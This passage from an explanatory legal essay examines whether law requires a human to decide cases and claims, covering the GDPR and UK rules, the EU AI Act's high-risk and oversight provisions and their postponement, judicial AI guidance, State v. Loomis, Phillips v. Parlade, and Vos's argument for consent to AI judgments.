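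The British act treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a clerk who approves everything wouldn't count. It doesn't define "meaningful" in detail, though ministers can make regulations on the subject. Neither the British nor the EU rules protect a company as such, so the manufacturer couldn't use them against an insurer whose software had rejected its claim.

The US has no equivalent federal law. People who challenge a public agency can rely on the constitutional right to due process, which generally entitles them to notice and a chance to be heard before the government takes their property. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the appeals court let claimants pursue a due process case over Michigan's automated fraud findings. But due process doesn't necessarily require a person to make the first decision.

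### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. The list in *Annex III*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, and systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

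The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples for courts:

| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts small-claims decisions or orders for payment | Yes |
| Reads the facts of a case and suggests how precedents apply | Yes |
| Finds similar past cases and suggests text for the decision | Yes |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual points it missed | No, if it doesn't suggest answers |
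| Transcribes hearings | No |
| Assigns cases by judges' workload and specialism | No |

The limits of the high-risk category may still change, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were out for consultation in May. A European version of the AI arbitrator would clearly be high-risk. A program that a company uses to decide whether to settle would not be, because the list of high-risk uses covers tools for judges and arbitrators but not tools for the parties.

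Robodebt might also have fallen outside the act, even though the list includes reclaiming benefits. The act isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's central step was a division. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to any automated processing of personal data.

The act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though awareness is a modest protection because it doesn't give a busy reviewer more time.

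Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system, not that they judge each case. It requires separate confirmation by at least two people only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, not for systems that issue judgments. A court could arguably comply by letting a system issue small-claims decisions while an official watched for malfunctions.

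Recital 61, part of the act's preamble, is much stricter. It says that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity." A recital helps courts interpret a law, but it doesn't create a duty by itself. Another recital, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, adds that classifying a system as high-risk doesn't make its use lawful under other laws. Whether a European court could let AI decide a case therefore depends mainly on national law and human rights law.

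None of the high-risk requirements is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the act over-regulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

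A system already in use before December 2027 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that started using a drafting tool in November 2027 might therefore have it for more than two and a half years before the oversight rules applied. A private arbitration body could in theory use an older system indefinitely, but it would have to forgo significant improvements, which would be a serious drawback when models improve every few months.

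The act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of a listed high-risk system. The 2026 regulation postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk, but not the right itself, so it isn't clear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

### Judges who use AI

Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) quotes a US judge named Schlegel, who thinks judges have to be more careful with AI than lawyers and litigants. "When we sign an order, if there's something wrong in it, that's the law," he said. A judge can catch a lawyer's invented case before it does harm, but a mistake in the judge's own order takes effect unless someone gets it changed.

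In England and Wales, judges have had official guidance on AI since 2023, most recently updated on 31 October 2025. They must check any information from an AI tool before they use or rely on it, and treat whatever they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. The guidance lists summarising text as a task where AI may be useful but doesn't recommend AI for legal analysis. It makes judges personally responsible for what they produce. But they generally don't have to disclose how they prepared a judgment, so a party may never learn that the judge used AI to help write it.

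The best-known US decision on judges and algorithms is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. When sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge mentioned his high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge a secret formula and that the scores described groups of people, not him.

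The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must also warn judges about its limits, including that its formula is secret and that it relies on group data. The court's position is close to Bex and Prakken's view that a forecast can't be the legal ground for a decision.

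The rule forbids AI from sentencing without human assistance, but it's hard to enforce. A judge who was swayed by a high score can still list the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record as reasons, and an appeal court can't tell which factors mattered. The warnings also don't help a judge decide how much weight to give a particular score.

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, T. Matthew Phillips sued Mari Parlade, a Nevada judge who had handled his family case, alleging that she had left a ruling entirely to AI. He argued that such a ruling wasn't a judicial act and that she had therefore lost the immunity that normally protects judges from lawsuits over their decisions.

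A federal court dismissed Phillips's suit against Judge Parlade on 12 August 2026. Berman (2026) explains in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* that the court considered the kind of act Phillips challenged. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and Phillips alleged nothing that happened outside her chambers. She was therefore immune even if everything he said was true. Berman adds that no fact in the decision suggests she used AI at all. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that Phillips, a licensed California lawyer, represented himself and may have to explain to the court why it shouldn't declare him a vexatious litigant.

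Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the court didn't decide whether a judge may lawfully use AI this way, so the decision doesn't give judges permission to delegate. Immunity exists so that judges can rule without fear of lawsuits from the losing side, and it protects even malicious rulings. A party in Phillips's position can still appeal or complain to the body that disciplines judges. But an appeal court mainly reviews whether the ruling was legally sound, so the party might have no remedy if an AI system wrote a sound ruling and no judge ever considered the case.

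### Vos's argument for consent

Vos argues that courts shouldn't impose machine-made decisions on people without their free and fully informed consent. But he expects people to trust such decisions once they prove at least as reliable as human ones, and thinks many litigants would choose a cheap answer in minutes over a judge's answer in months or years. Early uses might include calculating injury damages or valuing shares in a shareholder dispute. He also sees no objection in principle to competent businesses choosing an AI arbitrator, although the loser might argue that enforcing the award would violate public policy.

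His objection to imposed decisions relies partly on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". He thinks an AI system can probably never be such a tribunal. He acknowledges that some people disagree, but doesn't describe their reasons or develop his own.

To decide whether a tribunal is independent, the European Court of Human Rights considers how its members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. An AI judge would be poorly protected from pressure if officials could rewrite its instructions. Someone who disagreed with Vos could reply that an independent body could control the instructions and publish them, and that a model has no career to protect. That is a good answer to the worry about pressure, but it doesn't address the objection that a tribunal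 has to consist of people.

Vos's other argument works even if he is wrong about Article 6. He considers the right to a human decision so deeply entrenched in criminal, civil, family and administrative cases that only legislation could change it. Legislators would have to settle difficult questions, such as whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. He adds that most countries have not built the necessary models or tested them for reliability and bias.

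Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, sounds more willing to start using AI. According to Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, she told a London conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making and that it could decide straightforward cases such as traffic or parking disputes.

The two judges' views may be close. Vos also expects people to accept automated decisions in small disputes, because those decisions cost less. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), which concerned a minor traffic offence, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that officials could impose a fine without a judge, provided the driver could then take the matter to a proper tribunal. By the same reasoning, software might lawfully decide a parking dispute first if the motorist could then have a judge decide it afresh. Legislators might still have to authorise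 the arrangement, but nobody would have to accept an AI system as a tribunal.

Consent to an automated decision suits two companies that can each afford a lawyer. But a tenant who has to choose between an automated answer today and a hearing in ten months may feel that she has no real choice. To give informed consent, she would also need to know how often the system is wrong, and nobody can tell her that without tests that most countries haven't carried out.

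People who never reply to a claim can't consent, and default judgments against them make up the great majority of civil judgments in England and Wales. When the claim is for a fixed sum, the court can generally enter a default judgment on request, without a judge considering who was right. Most people ordered to pay by these courts therefore never get the human decision that Vos wants to protect. They could have had one by responding, unlike people in a system that offers no judge. But replacing the clerk who enters a default judgment with software would take little away from them.

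### Which decisions need a person

The effect of these rules is easiest to see in particular decisions:

| Decision | Must a person judge the case first? |
|---|---|
| A US company's AI agent settles a small contract claim | No |
| A US lawyer advises a client to settle | Yes, under Formal Opinion 512 |
| Garfield.Law sends a client's claim to court | Yes, the client must approve it |
| A UK company's software decides to sue a customer | Usually no, but the customer can ask for a person |
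| An EU lender refuses a loan because of a credit score | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| A Wisconsin judge sentences someone with a risk score | Yes |
| An English court decides a defended claim | Yes, in Vos's view, unless legislation changes this |
| An English court enters a default judgment for a fixed sum | No |

Even where the law requires a human to make the decision, the rules seldom specify how much that person has to do. None of them sets a minimum time for reading a file, so a judge who spends 3 minutes on an AI-drafted decision has still formally made it herself. None requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, a requirement Green proposed for public agencies.

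Requiring judges to disclose when AI had drafted part of a ruling would make the existing rules easier to enforce. The losing party would know to check whether the reasons matched the evidence, and an appeal court could ask what the judge had done with the draft. Some judges might avoid useful tools for fear of more appeals. A court could limit that effect by requiring disclosure only when AI had suggested the result or written the reasons, not when it had corrected the spelling.
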